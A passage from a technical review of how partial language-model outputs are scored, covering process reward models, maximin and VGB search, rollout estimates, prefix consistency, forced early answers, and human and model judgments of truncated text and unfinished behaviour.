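The example adds rivals while keeping the number of viable prefixes at one, but a language model that writes more candidates usually produces more viable ones too. With two viable prefixes and 126 rivals, the risk falls to about 14%. In general, if the errors are normal with the same spread and viable prefixes have a fixed lead, drawing more candidates from the same mix makes a wrong choice less likely. More candidates tend to raise the top score, and a higher top score is more likely to belong to a viable prefix.

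Random noise of this kind therefore doesn't explain why Yu and colleagues sometimes found lower coverage when they generated more candidates and kept the same number. A consistent weakness in the scorer would explain it better. If the scorer gives very high scores to a rare kind of wrong step, a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one, and that candidate will rank at the top even without random noise.

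The theorem also assumes that every prefix is either viable or not. Since almost any prefix is viable in principle, the result is best read as comparing prefixes that have a good chance of succeeding with prefixes that have a very poor one.

### Whether early scores are the noisiest

Joo and Klabjan assume that the noise never increases as a solution gets longer, because the final answer is furthest away at the start. They cite Cinquin and colleagues, who write that the PRM's reliability "degrades with reasoning depth" but whose measurements agree with the assumption. The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The solutions averaged just under ten steps, so in a typical one the less reliable scores came at the beginning.

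The two papers are therefore compatible, but the correlations don't prove that early scores contain more noise. Even a perfect forecast correlates less with the outcome early on, because less has been decided. Suppose that after the first step, half the prefixes have a 60% chance of success and half have an 80% chance. Perfect forecasts would then have a correlation of only 0.22 with the outcome. If at a later step half the prefixes have a 40% chance and half are certain to succeed, the correlation rises to 0.65. This effect alone could explain a fall from 0.5 to 0.37.

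Measuring the noise itself requires comparing scores with rollout estimates at each step. The VinePPO study did this for critics and found that their errors grew towards the end, contrary to Joo and Klabjan's assumption. Critics and PRMs learn differently, so it remains unclear whether PRM errors also grow towards the end.

The bound doesn't depend on the answer, because it uses only the amount of noise at the given step. If the assumption is right, the risk at each step should fall as the solution proceeds, all else being equal, while the chance of having gone wrong at some step keeps rising. Whatever the reason, early scores predict the outcome less well in practice, so it makes sense to keep more candidates in the first few steps than later.

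### Keeping candidates that differ

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, starts from the idea that similar prefixes tend to have similar scoring errors. If the scorer overrates one kind of solution, ordinary beam search may fill all its places with that kind. Maximin search instead chooses the set of prefixes that maximizes

sum of scores − B · √( sum of similarities over all pairs in the set )

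The similarity is 1 for identical prefixes and close to 0 for very different ones. The sum counts each pair in both orders and each prefix paired with itself. B is an assumed limit on the overall size of the scorer's errors. Joo and Klabjan prove that if the errors stay within this limit and vary smoothly between similar prefixes, the subtracted term is the most the scorer could have overrated the whole set. The method therefore picks the set with the highest guaranteed total, hence the name.

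Suppose B is 0.3 and the search can keep two prefixes. Two near-copies that both score 0.9 have a similarity sum of 4, so their total is 1.8 − 0.3 × √4 = 1.2. If the second prefix scores only 0.8 but is completely different from the first, the similarity sum is 2 and the total is 1.7 − 0.3 × √2, or about 1.28, so maximin search keeps the different pair.

The method measures similarity by comparing the PRM's internal representations of the prefixes. It estimates B from how much the step scores vary within a solution, which Joo and Klabjan call a heuristic. The extra calculation added 0.27% to the running time at the smaller budget.

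They tested the method with two small language models and a PRM with 1.5 billion parameters, on four sets of mathematics problems and with budgets of 16 and 64 parallel solutions. They report average gains of 17–35% over ordinary PRM-guided search, and the best result in 14 of 16 settings, though four of those were ties. The gains are relative, and the largest come from AIME, a competition with only 30 problems a year. In one case accuracy rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, which is a relative gain of 88% but only two to three more problems solved. The simple average of the relative gains in the published results is between 3% and 28%, depending on the model and budget.

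The results on the 500 MATH problems are more informative:

| Method | Qwen, 16 | Qwen, 64 | Phi, 16 | Phi, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 75.2% | 76.8% | 63.4% | 65.8% |
| PRM-guided beam search | 72.4% | 76.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| Maximin search | 76.8% | 78.8% | 63.8% | 70.2% |

Ordinary guided search did little or no better than best-of-N, as in Cinquin and colleagues' experiments. Maximin search beat both in every column, with a lead of 0.4 to 4.4 points over best-of-N. The lead is modest and some of it may be chance, but it suggests that step scores contain useful information that ordinary beam search does not use.

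The method protects against errors that similar prefixes share. It may protect less against a bias towards a surface feature, such as a confident tone, if that feature appears in solutions that otherwise have little in common. Their representations might then be far apart, and the search could fill its places with solutions overrated for the same reason.

### A sampler that can go back

Beam search never returns to a prefix it has dropped. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can undo its choices. It is meant to sample answers in the right proportions, not to find the highest-scoring one. If answers are only correct or incorrect, the target is the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers, which is also FUDGE's target.

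They show how small errors build up under FUDGE's rule of multiplying probability by score. Suppose a model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and an answer is right if it contains no c. The scorer is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by 10%. Right answers contain equal numbers of a's and b's on average, but the rule produces an a 52.4% of the time. In an answer of 400 letters, this adds about ten a's, roughly one standard deviation of the normal variation. In 10,000 letters, it adds about 238, or nearly five standard deviations, so the outputs hardly overlap with typical right answers.

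The new method, VGB, works like this rule but can also delete the last token. At each move it chooses among these options in proportion to their weights:

weight of adding a token = base model's probability × score of the new prefix

weight of deleting the last token = score of the current prefix

VGB also stays where it is half the time, for technical reasons. Suppose the current prefix scores 0.9, but the scores after the possible next tokens average only 0.3. When VGB moves, it deletes the last token with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the prefix scored 0.3, like its continuations, the probability would be 50%. A prefix's true value equals the average true value after the next token, so a gap like the one between 0.9 and 0.3 is a sign of error, and VGB tends to retreat from prefixes that score higher than their continuations.

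In the long run, the errors cancel exactly. VGB steps forward to an overrated prefix more readily, but it also steps back from it more readily, by the same factor. It therefore visits finished answers in proportion to the base model's probability times the true reward, even if the prefix scores are wrong.

The main guarantee assumes that the score of every prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and that every finished answer receives its exact reward. Under these assumptions, the finished outputs follow the target distribution as closely as desired after roughly H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, where H is the number of tokens or blocks in an answer. Greater precision adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of moves. A run may stop at an unfinished prefix and need repeating, which raises the total to about H³. A refinement reduces this to H², which is still ten thousand moves for an answer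 of 100 blocks.

The first assumption is strict. If a scorer gives 0.01 to a single prefix whose true value is 0.5, ε is 49 and the factor (1 + ε)⁴ exceeds six million. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a second result that needs a limit only on the average error factors, in both directions, over prefixes of target answers, and doesn't require exact final rewards. Its guarantee is much weaker. For all but a share δ of the target answers, the method's probability of writing the answer is at most 48H(1 + ε)²/δ times lower than it should be. With H = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, that factor is 192,000. This rules out a loss that grows exponentially with length, but it doesn't ensure good output.

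The experiments were small and included strings of 32 brackets, test cases for simple Python functions and short sentences without the letter e. On the Python task, VGB matched the target distribution of lengths better than the step-by-step rule (an error of 69.8 against 92.2) and did about equally well on two other measures. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent. VGB usually needed more computation than the step-by-step rule, and the experiments didn't include the multi-step mathematics on which PRM-guided search had failed to beat best-of-N.

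## Testing a fragment by finishing it

Every scorer discussed so far predicts the ending of an answer from the text already written. The alternative is to have the language model finish the text several times and score the results. Researchers use these completions, called rollouts, to check critics, but rollouts can also replace a learned scorer.

### The estimate, its error and its cost

If the model writes K completions of a prefix, the Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix's value is their average final score:

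V̂(prefix) = (1/K) · Σ r(prefix + completion), summed over the K completions

For right-or-wrong outcomes, the standard error of this estimate is √( V(1 − V) / K ). It is largest at V = 0.5, and halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

The table shows how much compute this takes for an answer with 50 steps of equal length, if the model completes the answer after each of the first 49 steps and each completion is as long as the text it replaces.

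| Rollouts per prefix | Standard error at V = 0.5 | Tokens, as a multiple of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 196 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2,450 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 6,272 |

Comparing two prefixes takes even more rollouts. Separating a value of 0.5 from one of 0.6 by two standard errors takes about 200 from each prefix.

A small sample can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. If a prefix has a true success rate of 0.3, all eight rollouts will fail about 6% of the time, and the formula will then give a standard error of zero because the observed rate is zero. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* makes a related criticism of PRM training, which commonly treats the observed ratio as the true probability. The paper proposes treating the label as a count, such as two successes in eight, which preserves the sample size.

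Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, consider thorough resampling too compute-intensive for very large models or very long reasoning. On a smaller scale, it can reduce total training time. Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's critic with rollouts, which made each training step up to twice as slow for a seven-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for a smaller one. Training still reached standard PPO's best accuracy about 1.5 times faster with the larger model and 3 times faster with the smaller one. The smaller model's accuracy improved as they increased the number of rollouts per prefix from one to three and then nine.

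Rollouts can also guide a search. *TSR* (2026) scored a language-model agent's possible actions by playing each one through to the end of the task. Beam search with these scores beat best-of-N by 8.1 and 9.6 percentage points on a grid game and simulated online shopping. PRM-guided search often failed to beat best-of-N in mathematics, so poor prefix scores may be a large part of the reason, although the tasks are very different.

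### Does the same answer come back?

An ordinary rollout is useful only if something can score the finished answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara et al., 2026) introduces prefix consistency, which needs only a way to tell whether two answers are the same.

The method builds on majority voting, in which a model writes many reasoning traces for a problem and the system returns the most common answer. Iwase and colleagues cut each trace after 75% of its tokens and had the model write the rest again. An answer gets a full vote if both versions end with it and a smaller vote if only one does. The smaller vote is one eighth of a full vote under the steepest of their three weightings.

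They tested five open reasoning models on olympiad-level science problems and three mathematics competitions. In all 20 combinations, right answers came back more often than wrong ones. These four include the widest gap (third row) and the narrowest (fourth row):

| Model and benchmark | Right answers that returned | Wrong answers that returned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience | 66.0% | 22.3% |
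| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| Nemotron3-30B, Brumo 2025 | 75.6% | 15.3% |
| Nemotron2-9B, FrontierScience | 45.0% | 37.5% |

Some gap between right and wrong answers would appear even if the prefix contained no information. If a model gives the right answer half the time and spreads the other half evenly over five wrong answers, a second independent attempt will repeat a right answer 50% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. Majority voting already benefits from this scatter of wrong answers, so a better test is whether prefix consistency improves on majority voting.

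It can do so even when most traces are wrong. Suppose 30% of traces give the right answer and 70% give the same wrong one, with the return rates in the table's first row. The right answer then appears in both versions in 0.30 × 0.66, or 19.8%, of cases and the wrong one in 0.70 × 0.223, or 15.6%. When the two versions disagree, each answer gets one small vote, so those cases cancel out. The right answer wins, although it would lose an ordinary vote. Iwase and colleagues prove that, with only two possible answers and unlimited samples, the method succeeds when the share of right answers exceeds

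r_W / (r_C + r_W)

where r_C and r_W are the return rates of right and wrong answers. Here the threshold is about 25%, instead of 50% for majority voting.

Majority voting improves with more samples until it levels off, and Iwase and colleagues measured how many tokens each method needed to reach 99% of that improvement. In their main result, prefix consistency needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens across the 20 combinations, and up to 21 times fewer, including the tokens for the rewritten endings.

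The ratios are so large partly because majority voting gains very little from its last few million tokens. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, one of the best cases, one of the weightings needed about two thirds as many tokens as majority voting to reach 75% of the improvement. Differences in accuracy with the same number of tokens can also be small. With GPT-OSS-20B and a million tokens, majority voting solved 52.3% of the science problems and a weighted vote solved 53.2%.

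Prefix consistency brought no savings for Nemotron2-9B on the science problems, where wrong answers were almost as stable as right ones. Asking that model whether its answer was true identified correct traces better. On AIME, the method needed more tokens than majority voting for Nemotron3-30B, despite a 36.5-point gap in return rates. Single attempts were already right 90% of the time, so a better vote could add little. The rewritten endings were right only 77% of the time, which may also have worsened the result.

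Cutting earlier gives the model more room to change its answer, but takes more computation. When Iwase and colleagues moved the cut for GPT-OSS-20B on AIME from 75% to 25% of the way through the trace, the return rate fell from 87.8% to 73.0% for right answers and from 42.6% to 17.1% for wrong ones, which widened the gap. On the science problems, the gap narrowed slightly. The method can't be used with many commercial models because their developers hide the reasoning or show only a summary.

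### Forcing an answer early

A full completion may take thousands of tokens, but a forced answer takes only a few. To force an answer, the system stops the model's reasoning partway, adds the end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of a final answer, and has the model fill in the rest. Repeating this after every step and grading the answers shows how accuracy changes with the amount of reasoning.

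This curve can differ greatly from the value of the prefix. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses forced answers to estimate what a model can already answer, rather than what it could find by continuing. Suppose a model always gets a long multiplication right when it writes out the steps, but can't do it in one go. Rollouts would give its prefixes a value of 1 from the start, while forced answers would be wrong until nearly the end. A wrong forced answer is therefore weak evidence against a prefix when there are still steps to write out.

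Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, used these curves to train a system that stops reasoning when more of it is no longer worth the cost. They generated traces for about 40,000 mathematics problems, forced an answer after every paragraph and graded it against the known solution. The reward for stopping at a given point is

reward = accuracy of the forced answer − λ · tokens written so far

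With λ = 0.00001, every 1,000 tokens must raise accuracy by at least one percentage point to be worthwhile. The best rule is to stop when the reward for stopping now is at least as high as the expected reward for continuing and stopping at the best later point.

Suppose two prefixes each have a 40% chance of giving a correct answer if the model is forced to answer now. For the first, another 2,000 tokens would raise the chance to 90% with a penalty of 0.02, so the system should continue. For the second, another 10,000 tokens would raise it only to 45% with a penalty of 0.10, so the system should stop. A rule that stops whenever the current answer is likely enough to be right would treat the two alike. Ehab and colleagues prove that the best such rule can do arbitrarily worse than the best stopping policy.

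Their results for a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were:

| Benchmark | Full reasoning | With OS-Pruner |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 88.7%, 1,219 tokens | 88.0%, 496 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 77.4%, 3,377 tokens | 78.1%, 1,325 tokens |
| AIME | 48.0%, 9,873 tokens | 47.1%, 9,190 tokens |

The paper reports that traces were 20–60% shorter across most models and benchmarks, with an accuracy loss under 2%, but this model's traces were only 6.9% shorter on AIME. Another model, already trained to reason briefly, lost 7.5 points on AIME when the system cut its reasoning by about half. Preparing the training data also takes a lot of compute, about four days on four GPUs for the DeepSeek model.

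The result also depends on the wording used to force an answer. Without an opened answer box to fill in, the DeepSeek model often kept reasoning in the answer section, which defeats the purpose of the test. But the box can make a trace look worse than it is, because it leaves no room for work in the answer section. On one polynomial problem, the model used its reasoning only to recall the method and left the calculation for that section.

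### How early the outcome is settled

Forced-answer curves differ greatly between tasks. Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, forced answers were highly accurate from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, accuracy began near chance and rose gradually. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found a gradual rise even on school mathematics with two small Qwen models, which could almost never give the correct answer when forced to respond after only the first steps.

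Boppana and colleagues also had another language model read the unfinished reasoning and identify which answer, if any, it pointed to. On the recall questions, this method found the answer much later in the reasoning than forced answering did. A judge who sees only the text may therefore be uncertain about an outcome that is already nearly fixed.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that when a model was forced to answer without reasoning, its answer matched its usual one on 67% of forecasting questions and used at most a fiftieth of the compute. Reasoning improved accuracy by 1.9 points on questions similar to the training data.

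In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced models to give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The 32% is an average over very different tasks, including choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changed. Brief changes were common in multiple-choice and numerical tasks, at about three per trace, so the researchers smoothed the curves by ignoring any new answer that didn't last for several sentences.

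A single correct forced answer doesn't show that the outcome is settled. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an available answer, which is correct if forced now, from a stable one, which is also correct at every later check.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on a stable answer abruptly. In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to MATH-500 problems, the largest increase in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. This sentence came 43–68% of the way through that model's traces, depending on the benchmark, but only 13–23% of the way through those of a Gemma model. These figures exclude the easiest cases, where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning.

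To test whether the later text still mattered, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to AIME problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and made the model answer there, it still gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, it did so in 95%. Changing half of the later numbers reduced this to 72%, so the later text can still change the answer if it contains enough errors.

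These curves follow one trace to its end, so they don't show whether a different ending would reach the same answer. Iwase and colleagues' results for the same model suggest that it often wouldn't, since fewer than half of its wrong answers on AIME recurred when it rewrote the ending from the 75% point. Although the two studies selected traces and problems differently, an answer that is stable along one trace can still change when the model rewrites the ending.

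### What finishing the text can't settle

Rollouts show how a particular policy tends to finish a prefix, but a good ending may exist that the policy rarely produces. If one completion in 1,000 contains the key step of a proof, all 100 rollouts in a sample will miss it about 90% of the time. A score of zero is then a fair estimate of the prefix's value under that policy, but it doesn't show that the prefix can't be finished well. A different model might produce the good ending more often.

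The finished texts also need grading. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) produced training labels for one of its scorers by completing each prefix eight times and grading the results automatically, using unit tests for programs and a checker for instructions such as a required format. Essays, advice and most conversation have no such check. Prefix consistency can't replace it, because two good essays with the same opening may not resemble each other. A person or a model must therefore judge these texts, and Hariri and colleagues note that model judges are known to favour longer answers and answers in certain positions in a comparison.

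Finishing the text lets the judge avoid scoring a fragment. More rollouts reduce the sampling error but not the judge's bias. Suppose two openings lead to equally good essays, but the second leads to longer ones, and the judge gives longer essays an extra half point. With 1,000 rollouts from each, the second opening would appear half a point better, with a very small standard error.

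## Cut-off text read by people and by model judges

People and language models that judge essays, advice and conversation often see only part of a text, either because researchers shortened it to save raters' time or because a limit on output length cut it off.

### What readers notice as a text grows

The most direct experiment on excerpt length tested judgments of authorship rather than quality. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) showed raters the first 16 tokens of a passage and asked whether it was "definitely" or "possibly" written by a human, or "definitely" or "possibly" by a machine. Raters answered again after each longer excerpt, up to the full 192 tokens. Half the passages came from web pages and half from GPT-2, an early language model.

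After reading 16 tokens, raters by far most often answered "possibly human". They became more confident as the excerpts grew, and by the end they chose "human" and "machine" about equally often. They needed more text to settle on "machine" than on "human". Accuracy rose with length. At 192 tokens, students who had first worked through ten examples reached 71.4%, while untrained online workers were still at about 50%. For two of the three ways of sampling from GPT-2, the accuracy of trained classifiers also rose, from about 55% on the shortest excerpts to about 81% on the longest, so part of the difficulty is that a short excerpt contains little evidence.

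A likely reason for the early lean towards "human" is that people recognise machine text mainly by its mistakes, and openings contain fewer of them. If each stretch of 16 tokens had a 10% chance of containing a noticeable mistake, readers would find a mistake in 10% of openings but in 72% of full passages. For the same reason, a fair quality rating of an opening will often be too high as a forecast for the whole text.

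The votes drifted in a predictable direction, which a good forecast should not do. But votes are cruder than probabilities, so a rater who thought every opening was 55% likely to be human would vote "possibly human" every time, despite being almost perfectly calibrated. People's expectations also affect their judgments. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a systematic review from 2026, includes a study in which people identified an AI chat partner 85% of the time when they knew they might be talking to one, and 52% of the time when they did not.

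In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) had university students read ten-sentence passages one sentence at a time and stop at the first machine-written sentence. Every passage began with human writing, and a language model took over in about 90% of them. Over 21,646 rounds, the students picked exactly the right sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When a passage contained machine text, they stopped at a machine-written sentence 72.3% of the time, so they often noticed the change late. The scoring encouraged late stops by giving five points for the right sentence, one point less for each sentence of delay, and nothing for stopping too early.

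Students who cited irrelevance, a contradiction or a lapse of common sense as a reason for their choice averaged about 2.5 points, and those who cited grammar averaged 1.8. A reader can spot a contradiction or a change of subject only by comparing a sentence with earlier ones, so openings contain few of the most reliable clues.

Showing raters less text can also hide differences between models. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) cut passages at the end of a sentence after about 100 words and showed each passage all at once. Untrained raters were right 57.9% of the time when the machine text came from GPT-2 but only 49.9% when it came from GPT-3, a much larger model. Dugan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two models. They attribute this mainly to their sentence-by-sentence format, in which players decide with less context, but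 the two studies also used different raters and tasks. Even with the longer passages, Clark and colleagues' raters commented on form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as on content.

These experiments used models that are now very old. With newer ones, many readers do no better than chance, even on longer texts. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that non-experts reading articles performed at chance level, while five expert readers were highly accurate. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants gave human-written and machine-written news almost identical ratings for how human it seemed. Repeating the excerpt experiment with newer models would require experienced readers, because others might learn nothing from the extra text.

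### Half the clauses or the first half

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) asked whether people could check a long summary for factual errors without judging all of it. Three annotators judged every clause of 120 summaries of stories and biomedical papers as faithful or unfaithful to the source. A summary's score was its share of faithful clauses. The researchers then recalculated the scores from a random part of these judgments. Half the judgments ranked the summaries much as the full set did, with a Kendall correlation between 0.78 and 0.89. The paper's abstract gives only the top of that range.

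The annotators had worked through the entire summary, and the random clauses came from every part of it, so this result is not evidence that half a text is enough. A random sample gives the right score on average wherever the errors are, but the first half does so only if errors are equally common in both halves.

Suppose a summary has 20 clauses, and all of the first ten are faithful but only five of the last ten are. The true score is 75%. Scoring ten clauses chosen at random will give 75% on average, with a typical error of about 10 points. Scoring only the first ten will give 100% every time, no matter how many annotators score them.

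Each annotator judged a different random half of the clauses, so together the three covered about seven clauses in eight. Krishna and colleagues found that this gave more accurate scores than giving all three the same clauses. But judging only half the clauses increased the spread between annotators' scores by 30–40%. Sampling can also miss an isolated error, since a random half leaves out any given clause half the time.

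The study covered only faithfulness, which people can check clause by clause. Coherence depends on how the parts fit together, so a scattered sample may be a poor basis for judging it.

### Short openings for people, full texts for models

A more recent study, *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026), did show people the beginnings of texts. It compared diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Developers often evaluate these models by generative perplexity, which measures how predictable their output is to another language model. The study showed that incoherent text can score well on this measure, and collected preference judgments as an alternative.

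Nine people made 300 comparisons between 35-word openings, which came from twelve models and from real web text. Four model judges compared the full 1,024-token texts, so the people saw less than 5% of each text. Franca and Tong converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used in chess. People rated two models, ELF-M (1628) and Plaid (1594), above the real text (1555), but all four model judges put the real text first.

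One explanation is that the models' weaknesses appear only later in the text. Another is that people and model judges value different things. The study can't separate these explanations because it changed both the raters and the text length at once. The human result is also uncertain. The ratings imply that people would prefer ELF-M to real text about 60% of the time, but each source appeared in fewer than 50 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 7 points for a preference rate. Each pair of sources was compared directly only about four times.

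Franca and Tong therefore read the human ratings as broad tiers. As tiers, the ratings provide some information, since across the twelve models they had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the ratings from Nemotron, the most decisive model judge. Thirty-five words are enough to show clumsy grammar or unnatural phrasing, but not whether a text becomes incoherent or starts repeating itself 500 words later.

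A simple addition would be to have the model judges compare the 35-word openings too. If they also ranked ELF-M above the real text, length would be the likely cause of the disagreement. If they still preferred the real text, the cause would more likely be a difference in how people and models judge.

### Model judges and truncated answers

A model judge can read everything it receives, but a length limit may already have cut the answer off. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, with small models fine-tuned to give feedback to dental hygiene students. They compared judges' scores for 35 answers cut off at 1,536 tokens with their scores for 365 complete ones. In each cell below, the score for truncated answers comes first.

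| Judge | Completeness | Instruction following | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.800 / 0.854 | 0.636 / 0.816 | 0.607 / 0.990 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.914 / 0.947 | 0.693 / 0.864 | 0.979 / 0.992 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.892 / 0.939 | 0.629 / 0.992 | 0.629 / 0.998 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.829 / 0.846 | 0.271 / 0.955 | 0.436 / 0.981 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.807 / 0.781 | 0.714 / 0.991 | 0.479 / 0.988 |

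Most scores fell, but GPT-6.1 Sol rated the truncated answers slightly higher on completeness. DeShong and colleagues count this as a failure of the judge. That seems too harsh, because nearly all the truncated answers gave feedback and then ran on with repeated, unrelated or invented text until they reached the limit. The completeness score measures whether an answer covers the important clinical points, and an answer can cover them all before it starts to ramble. The difference is also tiny, equivalent to about four answers scoring one step higher on the five-step scale.

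The comparison therefore mainly shows how judges treat run-on text, and even that is hard to isolate. All 35 truncated answers came from one model, Qwen3-8B. The less-trained of its two versions in the comparison wrote 69% of the truncated answers but only 48% of the complete ones, so some of the lower scores may reflect the weaker version.

Cut-off answers often come mostly from one model. In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), 1,107 of 5,028 answers were incomplete, and 1,065 of those came from Gemini 3 Flash. The paper tests whether a classifier can identify the system behind an answer, so a missing ending could reveal the system. To check for this, the paper repeats the analysis with every answer cut to 800 characters and again with complete answers only. Studies of answer quality could take the same precautions, although cutting every answer would limit them to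 judging openings.

Judges can give low scores when the missing part of a response contains the answer. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) found that length limits had cut off 65% of responses on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and 57% on MedQA, a medical equivalent. The judge typically scored these responses 0 or 1 out of 2. Such scores are reasonable for a response that never states its choice, but they don't show whether the model could have answered the question with a higher length limit.

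Length limits can also differ between the models in a comparison. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested twelve models on questions about Indian financial regulation, with output limits from 200 to 2,048 tokens and no explicit limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because these differences could distort the results, Pall also reports the main finding for only the questions where no answer was cut off. This removes the effect of truncation, but it doesn't show how a judge's score for a complete answer would change if the same answer were cut off.

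### The missing comparison

There appears to be no published study in which people rate the same chatbot answers both cut off and complete. Rashid and colleagues ran a similar test with pairs of summaries, but showed each pair at only one length. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested automatic metrics by introducing errors into texts and checking whether the scores fell as they should. BERTScore, which measures a text's similarity to a reference, performed badly on truncated summaries.

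Reward models trained on shortened answers don't show how people judge cut-off text either. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that training on the first 40% of each answer gave slightly better accuracy on a standard test than training on full answers (76.35% against 75.85%). But the preference labels were for the full answers, so the result doesn't show which answer people would have chosen after reading only the first 40%.

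The missing experiment would use answers from several models. Researchers would keep each complete answer and also make versions cut at the end of a sentence, after roughly 10%, 25% and 50% of its length. Different people would rate each version, since someone who had already rated the opening might stick to that view. Those who saw a cut version would rate both the text so far and how good they expected the complete answer to be. Two separate groups would rate the complete answers, to show how much readers disagree after seeing the whole text. That disagreement would give a realistic standard for the early ratings.

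Another group could read random sentences from the whole answer, with the same total length as the opening. If they predicted the final rating better than readers of the opening did, the position of the text would matter as well as the amount. This comparison would work best for factual accuracy, which depends less on sentence order.

A test for early-score bias could compare answers that open confidently with answers that open plainly, with each answer rated once cut off and once complete. An 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference in how far the two groups' ratings change would require at least 500 answers of each kind, assuming each rating on a seven-point scale has random noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Model judges could score the same versions at little extra cost, which would separate the effect of length from the effect of the type of judge.

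## What people assume about the missing ending

Research on robots and game-playing programs has relied on judgments of unfinished behaviour for years. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. People took three to five seconds per pair, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The clips usually started from different situations and stopped in the middle of the action. Training an algorithm on such choices requires an assumption about what people compare when they can't see what happens next.

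### Reward and regret

The standard assumption, which Christiano and colleagues used, is that people add up the reward inside each clip and ignore everything outside it. This sum is the *partial return*. With the same function σ as in the Bradley-Terry model, the formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ r in A − Σ r in B )

where r is the reward at each moment, according to what the person wants.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible conduct. They call this shortfall *regret*. If chance plays no part, the formulas are

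regret(clip) = V\*(start) − [ Σ r in clip + V\*(end) ]

P(A preferred to B) = σ( regret(B) − regret(A) )

V\* is the total reward that perfect decisions would earn from a given situation onward. A clip that contains only perfect decisions has a regret of zero. When chance is involved, the formula uses each action's expected result, not its actual one, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

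Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the car starts close to a crash and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the first car can no longer stop in time, and the reward is 2 for reaching the destination, −1 for a scrape, and −5 for a crash, which ends the trip.

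| | Car about to crash | Car that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inside the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Best possible future at the start | 2 | 1 |
| Best possible future at the end | −5 | 2 |
| Regret | 7 | 0 |

If people judged by partial return, 73% of their choices would go to the car that is about to crash, because nothing bad has happened to it yet. If they judged by regret, more than 99% would go to the car that escapes.

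The two formulas agree on complete runs that start from the same situation, if chance plays no part, because no future remains to consider. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes a similar point and simulates human judgments of complete runs only. The choice of formula matters for unfinished behaviour, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) still treats both as mainstream.

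### Which formula fits real choices

Knox and colleagues tested the formulas with a game in which a delivery van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. The van earns 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses 1 or 2 with each move. The grid also contains coins and roadblocks. Participants learned the rewards as dollar amounts, played the game themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

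The regret formula predicted these choices slightly better than partial return did. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that regret typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 57%, and partial return gave it about 54%.

Another comparison gives more convincing evidence that people took the future into account. Among pairs with the same difference in reward inside the clips, people still tended to choose the path that improved the van's prospects more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

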